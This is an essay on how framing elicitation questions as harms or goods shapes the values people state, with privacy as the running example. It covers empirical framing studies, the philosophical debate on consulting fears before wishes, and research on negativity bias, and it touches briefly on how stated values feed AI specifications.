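# Asking people what they fear losing or what they hope to gain: how the question shapes the values they state

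## Four ways a question can be negative, and what counts as a reliable answer

Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or reveal what they value. Economists use it to put a price on clean air, doctors use it to find out which treatment a patient wants, and AI companies have begun to use it to decide how their systems should behave. Whoever writes the question has to decide early whether to ask what people want to avoid (harms) or what they want to bring about (goods). The two questions often lead to different values, and then someone has to decide which answer to rely on.

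Privacy is a useful test case because nearly everyone wants it but few people can say how much they value it. Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 to give someone access to it. The second figure is sixteen times the first, while studies of other goods often find a ratio of about two. This gap appeared even though nobody in the survey had to name a fear. A pollster could also have asked what people dread about a data leak, what an AI assistant must never do with a secret, or which of two apps they would delete. Each of these questions is negative in a different sense.

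### The four contrasts

The simplest contrast is between bad and good outcomes. A pollster can ask a shopper what harm might come from a supermarket's record of her purchases, such as an insurer learning how much she drinks, or what good might come from it, such as the supermarket warning her about a recalled food. The two questions lead people to think about different things.

Losses and gains also need a reference point, the state against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) changed the reference point but kept the outcomes the same. Their assistants stood outside two women's clothing stores in a mall near Pittsburgh and gave shoppers a gift card for filling in a survey. A $12 card linked the shopper's name to what she bought with it, while a $10 card was anonymous. Some shoppers received the $10 card and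 could swap it for the $12 one, which amounts to selling their data for $2. Others received the $12 card and could give up $2 to become anonymous.

A shopper who prefers a $10 anonymous card to a $12 card linked to her name should keep the anonymous card if she starts with it and swap for it if she doesn't. Shoppers were given their first card at random, so about the same share of each group should have ended up with the anonymous card. Instead, 52.1% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while 9.7% of those who started with the other card swapped for it. Acquisti and colleagues attribute this mainly to loss aversion, the tendency of a loss to outweigh a gain of the same size. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the stakes were two dollars and the shoppers were all women at one mall, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

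People easily confuse a loss with a negative description of an outcome. In a standard experiment on framing effects (changes in people's answers when the wording changes and the facts do not), participants choose between a sure result and a gamble with lives at stake. In the textbook finding, they prefer the sure result when the problem is about gains and the gamble when it is about losses. But even within the gain version, the same sure result can be described as "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will not be saved". According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which covers 81 variants of such problems, the textbook pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions give the positive information, the negative information or both. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) had proposed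 a typology of framing effects years earlier to clear up such confusions.

Prohibitions require restraint and prescriptions require action, but both can serve to prevent the same bad outcome. For example, "Never pass on a user's address" and "Warn a user who is about to post her address in public" both guard against the harm of exposing an address. *Proscriptive versus Prescriptive Morality* (Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp, 2009) ties prohibitions to avoiding bad outcomes and prescriptions to reaching good ones. This pairing is common, but the paper's own examples of prescriptive conduct include relieving suffering, which starts from something bad.

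A writer also can't always turn a prohibition into a prescription, or the reverse. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues grant that "do not lie" and "tell the truth" mean nearly the same thing, but ask what the positive form of "do not steal" would be. In their seven studies, participants saw prohibitions as concrete and mandatory, and prescriptions as more abstract and discretionary. Participants also blamed people more for breaking a prohibition and gave them more credit for following a prescription. So someone who rewrites a prohibition as a prescription may loosen it without meaning to. It is less clear whether people also obey prohibitions better. *Is Thou Shalt Not > Thou Shalt?*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, describes the research on this question as unsettled and sets out to test it by pooling experiments on observed behaviour.

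The last kind of negative question asks people what they would reject instead of what they would choose. Suppose one messaging app is middling in every respect, and another has superb encryption but uploads the user's whole address book. A pollster can ask which app to keep or which to delete, and the two questions are logically equivalent because either answer leaves one app. Shafir, in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), found that people give more weight to good features when they choose and to bad features when they reject. An option with strong merits and strong faults, like the second app, therefore tends to do well when people choose and badly when they reject.

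With privacy as the subject throughout, each contrast can vary while the others hold still:

| Contrast | Negative form | Positive form | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or good outcomes | What harm could come of a shop's record of your purchases? | What good could come of it? | The record; nobody gains or loses anything, writes a rule or picks an option |
| Losses or gains | You have the anonymous card. Will you give it up for $2 more? | You have the named card. Will you give up $2 to be anonymous? | The two cards and the two possible results |
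| Prohibition or prescription | Should an assistant never pass on a user's address? | Should an assistant warn a user who is about to post her address? | The harm that the rule is there to prevent |
| Rejecting or choosing | Which of these two apps would you delete? | Which would you keep? | The apps, and the fact that one remains |

A question can also be negative in one way but not in another. "Which of these five data leaks worries you most?" asks people to choose among bad outcomes, while "Which of these five conveniences could you do without?" asks them to reject a good one. The gap between $5 and $80 is therefore evidence about losses and gains, but it doesn't show whether people describe their fears better than their hopes.

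### What a reliable answer might be

People who call an answer reliable can mean at least four things, and it pays to ask which.

A person's answers are consistent if they stay the same when the question is repeated or replaced with an equivalent one. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked for this consistency in two collections of ratings of AI prompts and replies. At the extremes, one annotator (a person who rates such material) rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, but rated a differently worded request for much the same help at 0. For prompts the researchers judged equivalent, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, and 16.7% were more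 than 30 points apart.

The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, so it may not mean that they saw the harm more clearly. A person can also consistently interpret a question in a way that wasn't intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question would not reveal this difference.

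The same problem affects agreement, meaning whether different people give the same answer. Ten people who all endorse "respect privacy" may each have a different intruder in mind.

Completeness is the share of a person's values that the answer captures. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons annotators gave for preferring one AI reply to another with survey responses about how AI should behave in general. The annotators focused on direct, correct, useful answers. Fairness and safety came up much more often in the survey. One survey respondent put user privacy among the most important principles, but an annotator comparing two polite replies would have no reason to mention privacy.

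Finally, predictive validity is whether stated values match later choices in concrete cases. Privacy concerns are often said to fail this test. Acquisti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who voiced strong concern about privacy handed over personal information for small discounts. These people were being asked to sell their information, a choice with its own reference point, and they might have behaved differently under another default. A mismatch shows that something changed between the statement and the choice, but not which of the two to trust.

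An invented case shows how these can differ. Ten tenants share a hallway where the landlord has installed a camera. Long interviews would show that every tenant cares about four things: keeping visitors private, deterring thieves, tracing lost parcels, and noticing when an elderly neighbour hasn't come out. When asked about harm ("What should the camera never be used for?"), all ten say "watching who visits me", and all ten say it again a month later. When asked about benefits ("What should the camera do for you?"), each tenant names two of the three uses, but tenants differ in which two they name, and a month later four of them have swapped one use for another.

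The harm question does better than the other question on consistency, ten tenants to six, and on agreement. It does worse on completeness, capturing one concern in four against two in four. Which question has the better predictive validity depends on which real requests come up. When the landlord asks who stays overnight, the harm answers perfectly predict the tenants' refusal. When a tenant asks for footage of a missing parcel, which would also show visitors, the harm answers suggest another refusal, but nine of the ten tenants vote yes.

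### Preferences that the question helps to build

It may be impossible to say which answer comes closest to what people truly value, because they may have no settled value before a pollster asks. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the evidence on preferences favoured the third umpire.

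Much of that evidence concerns gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. But when the players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other, so their choices and their prices implied opposite preferences.

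Preferences that ran in a circle are unlikely to explain the players' reversals. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a sure sum of money to the comparison in later experiments, only 10% of the reversals had this form. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent methods of asking lead to the same ranking. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds and to reasons one could defend. Reversals also occur with public values. In one experiment Slovic describes, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

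None of this makes preferences arbitrary. Two teams of economists eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Decisions about privacy rarely involve any of these conditions. Researchers have also disagreed about how much "constructed" should mean. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson's case for "inherent" preferences, holds that people can construct a preference and still have a stable one. *Values and preferences* points out that if "constructed" means only "sensitive to context", then all preferences are constructed, which makes the term much less interesting.

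In the gift-card study, Acquisti and colleagues also offered one group a $12 anonymous card or a $10 named one as a check, and 95.7% took the anonymous card, which was better on both counts. So the shoppers valued both money and anonymity, but had no fixed rate of exchange between them. Two further groups chose between the original pair of cards without being given one first, which should have been a neutral test. The anonymous card was chosen by 42.2% when the description listed it first and 26.7% when it came second, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With four percentages ranging from 9.7 to 52.1 for the same pair of cards, it is hard to say which one measures the true value of privacy.

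This is why the "true value" is a poor standard for comparing questions about harms with questions about goods. Researchers can at least check consistency, agreement, completeness and predictive validity. Slovic draws a further lesson from colleagues who studied how people value the environment. Survey designers had seen themselves as archaeologists uncovering a value, but they should see themselves as architects building one they can defend. That seems right, and it makes designers responsible for their choice of question.

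### How stated values reach an AI

A specification is the set of written rules, principles or training data that defines how an AI system should behave, and stated values enter it by two main routes. One is a constitution, a written list or account of principles that a developer uses to train a model. In the original method, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and further training then rewards the answers that an AI judge prefers based on the same principles. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Model Spec sets out, among other things, whose instructions its models should follow. Public answers can change these texts directly. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model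 Spec and adopted changes based on the disagreements.

The other route is preference data. Annotators see two replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then tunes the main model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Nobody has to write down a principle, so the reasons behind the picks can get lost. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who types, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to restate the concern "in English". The other is longer and asks what the two words mean. The annotator preferred the longer reply, and someone who saw only that choice might conclude that annotators like detail. But the annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive. Even with those reasons, a developer would still have to choose between a prohibition, such as "do not be dismissive", and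 a prescription, such as "be open and accommodating".

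## The philosophical argument for consulting fears before wishes

An AI developer choosing between "do not be dismissive" and "be open and accommodating" must decide whether to start from something bad or something good. Philosophers had already debated which should come first. In the twentieth century, several of them, with very different politics, concluded that people who want to know what they value should start with what they fear or suffer.

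### Jonas and the heuristics of fear

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the case most directly in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a book about technology published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas thought that earlier moral philosophers could assume an action's effects stay close to the person who acts, but that modern industry can ruin the conditions of life for future generations. People therefore need a way to find out what they must protect.

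Jonas called his answer the "heuristics of fear". In his view, people perceive evil far more easily than good. Evil is more direct and compelling, people differ less about it, and it forces itself on them when they aren't looking. They also know what they don't want much sooner than what they want. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes Jonas's conclusion that philosophers should "consult our fears prior to our wishes" to find out what people truly value.

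The word "heuristic" comes from a Greek verb for discovering, though it can also mean a shortcut that gives up accuracy for speed. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, thinks Jonas mainly had discovery in mind. For example, a woman who has never thought about privacy may find out that she values it when she learns that a stranger has been reading her messages. An hour earlier, she might not have listed it among the things she wanted.

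Jonas limited the method in the same passage. He warned that what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear, and that its opposite is even less certain to be what most deserves desire. He called fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness, but surely not the last. So a pollster who follows Jonas can't rank harms by how much people dread them, or work out what people want by assuming it is the opposite of what they fear. Someone terrified of surveillance, for example, doesn't necessarily want above all else a life in which nobody knows anything about her.

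Jonas's account also contains a tension, because he says that evil forces itself on people but that they feel little fear for distant generations and have a duty to summon up that fear. He thought the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet, which most people weren't afraid of, was a greater danger than nuclear war. Ferguson interprets the duty as a call to exercise the imagination, for instance by asking pessimistic "what if" questions. So evils seem to be easy to perceive only when they are close. A pollster who only collects the fears that people already have is not doing what Jonas recommended.

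Jonas also wanted decision-makers to give a bad prognosis priority over a good one when the outcome is uncertain. Someone could reject this rule for acting as too cautious and still agree that we should consult fears before wishes to find out what people value.

### Popper on clear demands and easy agreement

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, also put evils first, but for nearly the opposite reason. Jonas wanted people to feel more for distant generations, while Popper distrusted anyone who asked the living to suffer for a distant ideal. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while fascism was spreading across Europe and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, described it as part of his "war effort". Popper made two claims in favour of starting from evils, which are easy to confuse.

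In a note to *The Open Society*, Popper wrote that ethics becomes clearer "if we formulate our demands negatively", that is, if we demand an end to suffering instead of the promotion of happiness. He compared this with science, which he thought advances by eliminating false theories. Suffering is a more definite target for a government than happiness, which can always be increased.

The other claim is that people can agree on the worst evils of their society much more easily than on an ideal form of social life. Popper made this claim in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels. Poverty, unemployment, war and disease are already here, and those who escape them meet others every day who can describe them. People know ideal goods only from their own dreams and those of poets and prophets, so they can proclaim these goods but can't really discuss them. Popper's 1940 lecture *Ideal and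 Reality in Society* had already suggested a test. Those who suffer can judge their condition for themselves, and everyone else can hardly deny that they wouldn't want to change places with them.

Popper argued that no science can decide between two ultimate ends, so people who plan a whole society around one of them must either win over their rivals or crush them. Such a plan also takes a long time to carry out, and because people's ideals change along the way, the planners have to suppress second thoughts too. Popper's alternative was to pick the most urgent evil and patiently persuade people that they could get rid of it.

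A clear demand doesn't always win agreement. "No abortions" is clear but divides people bitterly, while nearly everyone supports the vaguer demand to "reduce misery." Clarity should help one person answer consistently, because they are more likely to interpret a clear demand the same way twice, but it won't necessarily help different people agree. Even demands that are both clear and widely shared may not cover everything people value. Popper didn't want political demands to do so, because he thought governments should leave happiness to people's private efforts.

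A weakness in the agreement claim is that Popper compared concrete evils with abstract goods, so the evils may be easy to discuss more because they are concrete than because they are bad. A free library in every town is a concrete good, and people might agree on it fairly quickly. Exploitation is an abstract evil, and revolutionaries have killed one another over what it is and how to end it. A remark quoted in *Ethical Foundations of Popper's Philosophy* (1995) suggests how much Popper cared about concreteness. He thought that perhaps the greatest strength of Christianity was that it described human suffering very concretely instead of appealing to abstract speculation.

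Popper's examples also go beyond naming an evil to proposing a remedy. He proposed to fight poverty by guaranteeing everybody a minimum income, but people who all hate poverty still argue about that. His 1940 lecture offers the answer that a plan for a single institution causes less controversy because it is fairly simple, does little damage if it fails and is easy to correct. This is a good argument for small reforms, but it applies just as well to those that add something good, such as the library.

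### Evils that everyone might recognise

Other philosophers tried to say which evils people agree on. In her 1989 essay *The Liberalism of Fear*, the political theorist Judith Shklar argued that liberals don't have to share a highest good because they can start from a worst evil. For her, this was cruelty and the fear it creates, above all when the state inflicts cruelty on people who can't resist. She used this starting point to argue for limits on government, such as the rule of law and the division of power.

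Ferguson notes that few scholars have compared Shklar with Jonas, although the two knew each other. The comparison is useful because they give fear different roles in their theories. Jonas treats fear as a way to discover evils and wants citizens to cultivate it. Shklar considers fear itself one of the evils, so she would have good reason to worry about a government that cultivated it for a noble purpose.

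In *Morality* (1998), the American philosopher Bernard Gert listed the basic evils as death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. He argued that it is irrational to want any of these for oneself without an adequate reason, so all rational people try to avoid them. Stuart Hampshire, a British philosopher who had interrogated Nazi officials during the war, relied more on history. In *Innocence and Experience* (1989), he held that cultures have irreconcilable conceptions of the good life, but that people everywhere recognise certain great evils, including murder, enslavement, starvation and torture.

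### The argument in four steps

None of these philosophers gave quite the same argument, but their points fit together:

1. Perception: people notice what is bad more quickly and directly than what is good.
2. Agreement: people disagree less about what is bad than about what is good.
3. Urgency: evils that people suffer or face need attention sooner than goods that they lack.
4. Method: so people who want to find out what they value, and to act on it together, should ask about evils first.

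Whether bad things stand out more than good ones is largely a question for psychologists, who have studied it at length. But some evils plainly go unnoticed. If thieves copy a hospital's records, the patients feel nothing that day, and some may never find out. Jonas implicitly admits that perception fails in such cases when he argues for a duty to imagine distant harms. The premise that evils force themselves on people's attention is most plausible for pain, hunger and other evils that people feel as they happen.

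The claim that people agree about harms faces more serious objections. Popper admitted that some people love and venerate violence and would find life without it shallow. Such people are rare, but disputes about what counts as harm are common. Opponents in the abortion debate mostly agree that killing an innocent person is terrible, but disagree about whether abortion does that. People have similar disputes about assisted dying and mockery of a religion. Even people who share a list of evils may rank them differently, as Gert accepted. During an epidemic, one rational person may think a quarantine takes away too much freedom, while another may think it prevents enough deaths to be worth it.

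A defender can reply that people still agree on the core cases, and that they'd agree on far less if asked to describe an ideal society. That seems true, but nobody needs a survey to learn that people oppose torture. Policy writers mostly want guidance on the disputed cases, where agreement about evils is weakest.

It is also doubtful that evils as such attract more agreement than goods. "Nobody should starve" names an evil and "everyone should have enough to eat" names a good, but they are about equally popular. People disagree about what should come after everyone has enough. An open question about evils tends to keep them close to that minimum, while an open question about goods invites them to go beyond it, and some will ask for equality, others for adventure or holiness. This would explain why asking about evils produces more agreement, but it also suggests that asking which goods make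 up the minimum ("What does everyone need?") could produce about as much.

Popper considered suffering more urgent because a suffering person makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. This supports relieving suffering before promoting happiness, but it gives less support to asking about fears before wishes, because asking takes little effort. A surgeon stops the bleeding before doing anything else, but in a calm consultation can ask the patient both what she dreads and what she hopes to do after the operation.

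The order of questions may also have a drawback. If Slovic was right that people often construct their preferences while they answer, the fears they have just named may influence the hopes they name next. Fear, Jonas's "first word", would then also affect the conclusion. Ferguson makes a related complaint that Jonas gives little guidance on how to move from fear to something productive.

Urgency matters more when there is time for only one question, or when nobody could undo a mistake. Forgetting to ask about a fatal side effect is much worse than forgetting to ask about a minor benefit, but only because the effects differ in size and permanence. Missing a large and permanent benefit would also be a serious mistake.

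The argument supports asking about evils first as a reasonable way to quickly get answers that many people share, especially about harms they have felt. It gives no reason to think that the answers will be complete.

### Missing goods, hopes and false alarms

Someone who calls a change a loss must apparently already know what was good about the thing she lost. If so, knowledge of goods comes first after all. Jonas had made a similar point in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), in a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes. He wrote that diagnosing a sickness implies an idea of health, and that people who struggle against misery and injustice must face the question of what kind of life is fit for human beings. Gert's list also relies on goods, since "loss of freedom" and "loss of pleasure" identify two evils by naming two goods.

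The usual reply is that people can discover things in a different order from the one in which they explain them. A patient can know that her back hurts without being able to define health. Jonas also made an exception for extreme cases, where people don't need an idea of the good life to see that something is wrong. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that Jonas based the duty of responsibility on a theory of being, in which the existence of life is itself valuable, and not on fear. Fear has the smaller role of alerting people and moving them to act.

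This reply saves the method but makes it more dependent on follow-up questions. When tenants say they don't want a hallway camera to film their visitors, the landlord still has to find out what they'd lose. It might be dignity, protection from gossip or the freedom to have guests their families dislike. Each calls for a different rule about who may see the footage.

Ernst Bloch, a German Marxist philosopher, defended hope over fear in *The Principle of Hope* (*Das Prinzip Hoffnung*), which he wrote between 1938 and 1947. Jonas's German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, echoes Bloch's. Bloch describes fear as passive and confining, and says hope makes people broader and more active. He thought everyone daydreams about a better life, and that some of these daydreams are mere escapism but others can teach people to see what the world might become. He was especially interested in the "Not-Yet-Conscious",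 the new things that are only beginning to dawn on people. A question about fears is likely to miss these, because people don't dread losing something they have never had or imagined.

Jonas attacked Bloch in the last chapter of his book but later admitted he had been too harsh. He accepted that hope is a condition for action and wanted fear as a counterweight. He wrote that there are times when hope and daring should lead, but he didn't think his own was one of them. Bloch traced hope back to a "No to deprivation", which is a response to something bad. So Bloch's objection is stronger against a pollster who asks only about fears than against one who asks about fears first and then about hopes.

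A harder problem is that people's fears can be false, and others may have planted them. Bloch, looking back on fascism, wrote that fear has "creators" who are mostly easy to identify. Long before him, Aristotle's *Politics* advised those who cared about their constitution to excite fears and make faraway dangers seem close, so that citizens would stay on guard. Aristotle also recognized that emotion misleads people, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he compared the hot-tempered to dogs that bark at a knock on the door before they find out whether it's a friend. A planted fear can be as vivid as a sound one, so people can't use vividness to tell them apart.

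But wishes have the same weakness. Bloch called fraudulent hope one of the greatest malefactors of the human race and thought deception must work with hope to succeed. The risk of manipulation is therefore a reason to check both kinds of answer. One can ask whether a feared thing exists, how likely it is, and who gains from spreading the fear. Jonas's limit allows such checks, though he said little about them.

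Popper's version is easier to check because it starts with evils that people are already suffering. Someone who lost a job after a data leak can say what happened, and others can look into it. In this respect, "What has hurt you?" is a safer question than "What are you afraid of?" But that question doesn't help with a new technology that hasn't hurt anyone yet, which is the situation Jonas was worried about.

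Fear can also make people accept too much. Jonas wrote that a temporary loss of freedom might be permissible if humanity's survival required it, and recalled in his memoirs that Popper had publicly accused him of supporting dictatorial positions. Franzini Tibaldeo reads Jonas's remarks as a provocation, meant to show what people must avoid. Ferguson thinks Jonas's response hardly answers the charge. Either way, the dispute shows why it matters who interprets people's stated fears. A government can take "we are afraid of terrorism" as permission for measures that the same people would also have said they feared, if asked.

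### The painless destroyer

A person can accept the method of asking about evils first without accepting the claim about value that suffering counts for more than happiness, or the reverse. Someone might give joy and pain equal weight but ask about pain first because people describe it better. Someone else might think that only suffering matters but find that people reveal their suffering best when they talk about their hopes.

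Besides making points about clarity and agreement, Popper wrote that there is no moral symmetry between suffering and happiness, and that one person's pleasure can't outweigh another's pain. He proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

The philosopher Ninian Smart named this principle and attacked it in a two-page note, *Negative Utilitarianism* (R. N. Smart, 1958). He imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering that the people now alive will certainly experience to some extent before they die. A ruler whose only duty is to minimise suffering must therefore use the weapon, which nearly everyone would call wicked. The principle also makes a painless murder a benefit to the victim. Smart adds that even a painful murder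 might be a benefit, since the toothache and illness ahead of a man usually far exceed the brief pain of a dagger in his back.

Smart conceded to Popper that people agree more readily on evils than on goods. But he objected that even if the principle makes ethics clearer, it leads to absurd and even wicked judgements. He also noted that Popper had set two further principles beside it, tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny, which might forbid the ruler to act. Smart thought, however, that these principles are justified by their consequences. On his view, tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer that misery once the ruler had used the weapon.

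According to Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper replied that Smart's conclusion would follow if the principle were a test of right action, but that he had offered it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, similarly argued in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that a charitable reader shouldn't take Popper for a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense.

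Even so, someone who isn't a negative utilitarian can make the same mistake. Suppose a pollster asks people what they want to avoid, because people find that question easier to answer, and they name pain, grief and humiliation. A policymaker then treats the list as complete and judges an outcome better if it contains less of these things. By that standard, no outcome is better than an empty world, which contains none of them. Happiness is missing from the list because the pollster didn't ask about it, not because anyone argued that it is worthless.

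People would probably add death to the list, as Gert did, and that would rule out the weapon. But a painless death is bad largely because of the good things it takes away, so the list would depend on goods it doesn't include. Ord also describes a utopia full of love, excitement and joy that is about to lose almost all its happiness, though no one will die or suffer. The only pleasures left will be mild ones, like listening to muzak and eating potatoes. On the strictest form of negative utilitarianism, in which only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether anyone prevents this.

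Ord also rejects milder forms, including the view that happiness counts but suffering counts more. Suppose everyone in a group would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by how much they affect a person's own wellbeing. If suffering has a moral weight of *w* and happiness a weight of 1, the exchange is worth 10 − 5*w*, which is negative when *w* is above 2. A policymaker who used a weight of 3 would have to forbid an exchange that benefits everyone in the group. Ord points out that people make such exchanges all the time, such as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre.

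Ord does accept one view that resembles negative utilitarianism in practice. On this view, happiness and suffering have equal moral standing, but relieving suffering is more effective than promoting happiness in many common cases. The argument for consulting fears can support a similar position, since it gives a reason to start with harms but does not settle how much they should weigh against goods. A landlord who treated the tenants' fears about the camera as a veto would refuse to release even the parcel footage that most of them wanted released.

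## Negativity bias: whether people see and describe bad things more finely

Jonas claimed that people perceive evil more easily than good. Psychologists study this as negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good things of equal size, and to notice and describe them more finely. Only the finer noticing and describing would help someone trying to write values down, since a tenant can hate the hallway camera and have nothing more useful to say about it than "get rid of it".

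### The four parts of the bias

A cockroach can ruin a delicious meal by touching it, but no food can make a plate of cockroaches edible by touching it. Rozin and Royzman (2001) start from this example in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* and divide negativity bias into four parts: potency, steeper gradients, dominance and differentiation.

Potency means that a bad event has more effect on people than a good event of the same objective size. One example is loss aversion, which economists measure with a coefficient, λ. Rozin and Royzman concede that potency is hard to demonstrate when the two events don't share a scale such as money. Privacy usually lacks such a scale, since nobody knows how large a convenience would match a given leak.

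A steeper gradient means that, as events come closer, bad ones get worse faster than good ones get better. In a 1948 experiment, a psychologist measured how hard rats pulled towards food or away from an electric shock at different points in an alley. The pull away from the shock changed more steeply with distance. Rozin and Royzman also asked people to rate a day that would bring them one good event and one bad one, and people rated it more negatively if it was tomorrow than if it was a month away. They call the evidence for steeper gradients minimal. If the effect holds, a landlord who polls tenants the day before a camera goes up will hear more alarm than one who polls them a month earlier.

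Dominance means that a mixture of good and bad events seems worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose that for some person, losing $100 is exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. The two should cancel out, so if she feels bad about getting both, the loss has dominated. Potency can't explain this, because the larger win already makes up for the loss's greater potency. Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four parts. It could matter for preference data, where an annotator might mark down a helpful reply heavily for one rude sentence.

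Differentiation is the claim that people have more complex ideas about bad things than about good ones, and more ways of responding to them. Rozin and Royzman consider people's richer vocabulary for bad things the most reliable evidence for this. English speakers can complain of snooping, eavesdropping, stalking, leaking and blackmail, but they have little more than "privacy" and "discretion" to describe their privacy being respected. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee a precise answer, though, because people who know all these words may still just write "invasion of privacy" on a survey.

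Potency, gradients and dominance all concern how much a bad thing weighs. A policymaker can use them to predict strong feelings, but not what the feelings are about. Differentiation is the one that bears on specification, because a rule has to distinguish one case from another. There is also some evidence that people notice bad things more than equally extreme good ones. In one study that Rozin and Royzman describe, people had to name the colour a word was printed in. They took longer when the word named an undesirable trait, apparently because its meaning distracted them, even after the researchers balanced the good and bad traits for extremity. But the effect didn't appear for words that weren't traits.

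Rozin and Royzman also admit that the evidence of positive biases could fill a book. For example, people use positive words more often and tend to treat nearly neutral things as slightly good. One explanation is that good events are more common, so it is useful to expect them while watching for rare bad ones. These biases would make a question about harm less useful for a technology whose effects still seem mild, since people may assume it is slightly good.

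### Strong reactions and what they leave out

The best-known case for a general negativity bias is a review by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*. They found hardly any exceptions across emotions, relationships, learning, health and many other areas. In one diary study, people who had a bad day tended to feel worse the next day too, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the day after. In a more famous study, people who had won a lottery about a year earlier were no happier than a comparison group, but people paralysed in accidents were less happy. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that no one can show that winning a lottery is as large an event as becoming paralysed.

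The review is narrative and isn't based on a systematic literature search. It started from about 100 replies to an email sent to fellow psychologists, and it put breadth ahead of the strength of the evidence in any one area. Colleagues are more likely to remember a striking asymmetry than a study that found none. One co-author nevertheless says in the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* that the team looked hard for genuine exceptions, and that none has turned up since.

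In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, the philosopher Corns (2018) argues that the review by Baumeister and colleagues found no exceptions because "strength" can mean almost anything researchers measure. The review counts both slower and faster processing of bad information as signs that the information is strong. "Bad" is unclear too, because the review calls unpleasant things bad and beneficial things good. An academic may find detailed criticism of a draft both unpleasant to read and very useful.

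Corns's objection is strongest against the claim that a single law covers everything. It is weaker against a narrow claim tested with one measure that researchers fixed in advance, such as the claim that people's bodies react more to bad news. The political scientist Stuart Soroka and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 1,156 people in 17 countries, including Ghana, India, Chile and Russia. Each participant watched seven BBC World News reports in random order, some negative and some more positive, while sensors recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat even slightly. On average, participants reacted more to the negative reports.

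Responses vary a lot around the average. Khan's *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019) reports that about two in five participants showed either no bias or a bias towards positive news. MinnPost's *Worldwide, humans are more responsive to negative news, study suggests* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that some countries' samples would not have shown a significant bias on their own. It also notes that British broadcasts, even with captions, may not get the same reactions as local ones. Earlier American research had linked the bias to political ideology, but Fournier and Soroka (2020) found no strong support for the link across 17 countries. Age might matter, since *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults’ Mental Health* (2023) reports evidence of a positivity bias.

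More recent work supports the claim about attention. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology's dark view of human nature, cites randomised tests in which adding negative words to a headline increased clicks whatever the story was about. A click or a sweaty finger shows that something caught a person's attention, but it is very little evidence that she could explain what was wrong with it.

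### Finer distinctions in blame than in praise

Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, came closer to measuring how finely people judge. They asked whether people distinguish more between the stages leading to a bad act, such as thinking about it, wanting to do it and planning it, than between the same stages leading to a good one. A bad act might be setting fire to one's own house for the insurance money, and a good one might be paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction. They chose good and bad acts that people had rated as equally far from neutral, so that any difference wouldn't simply reflect one set of acts being more extreme.

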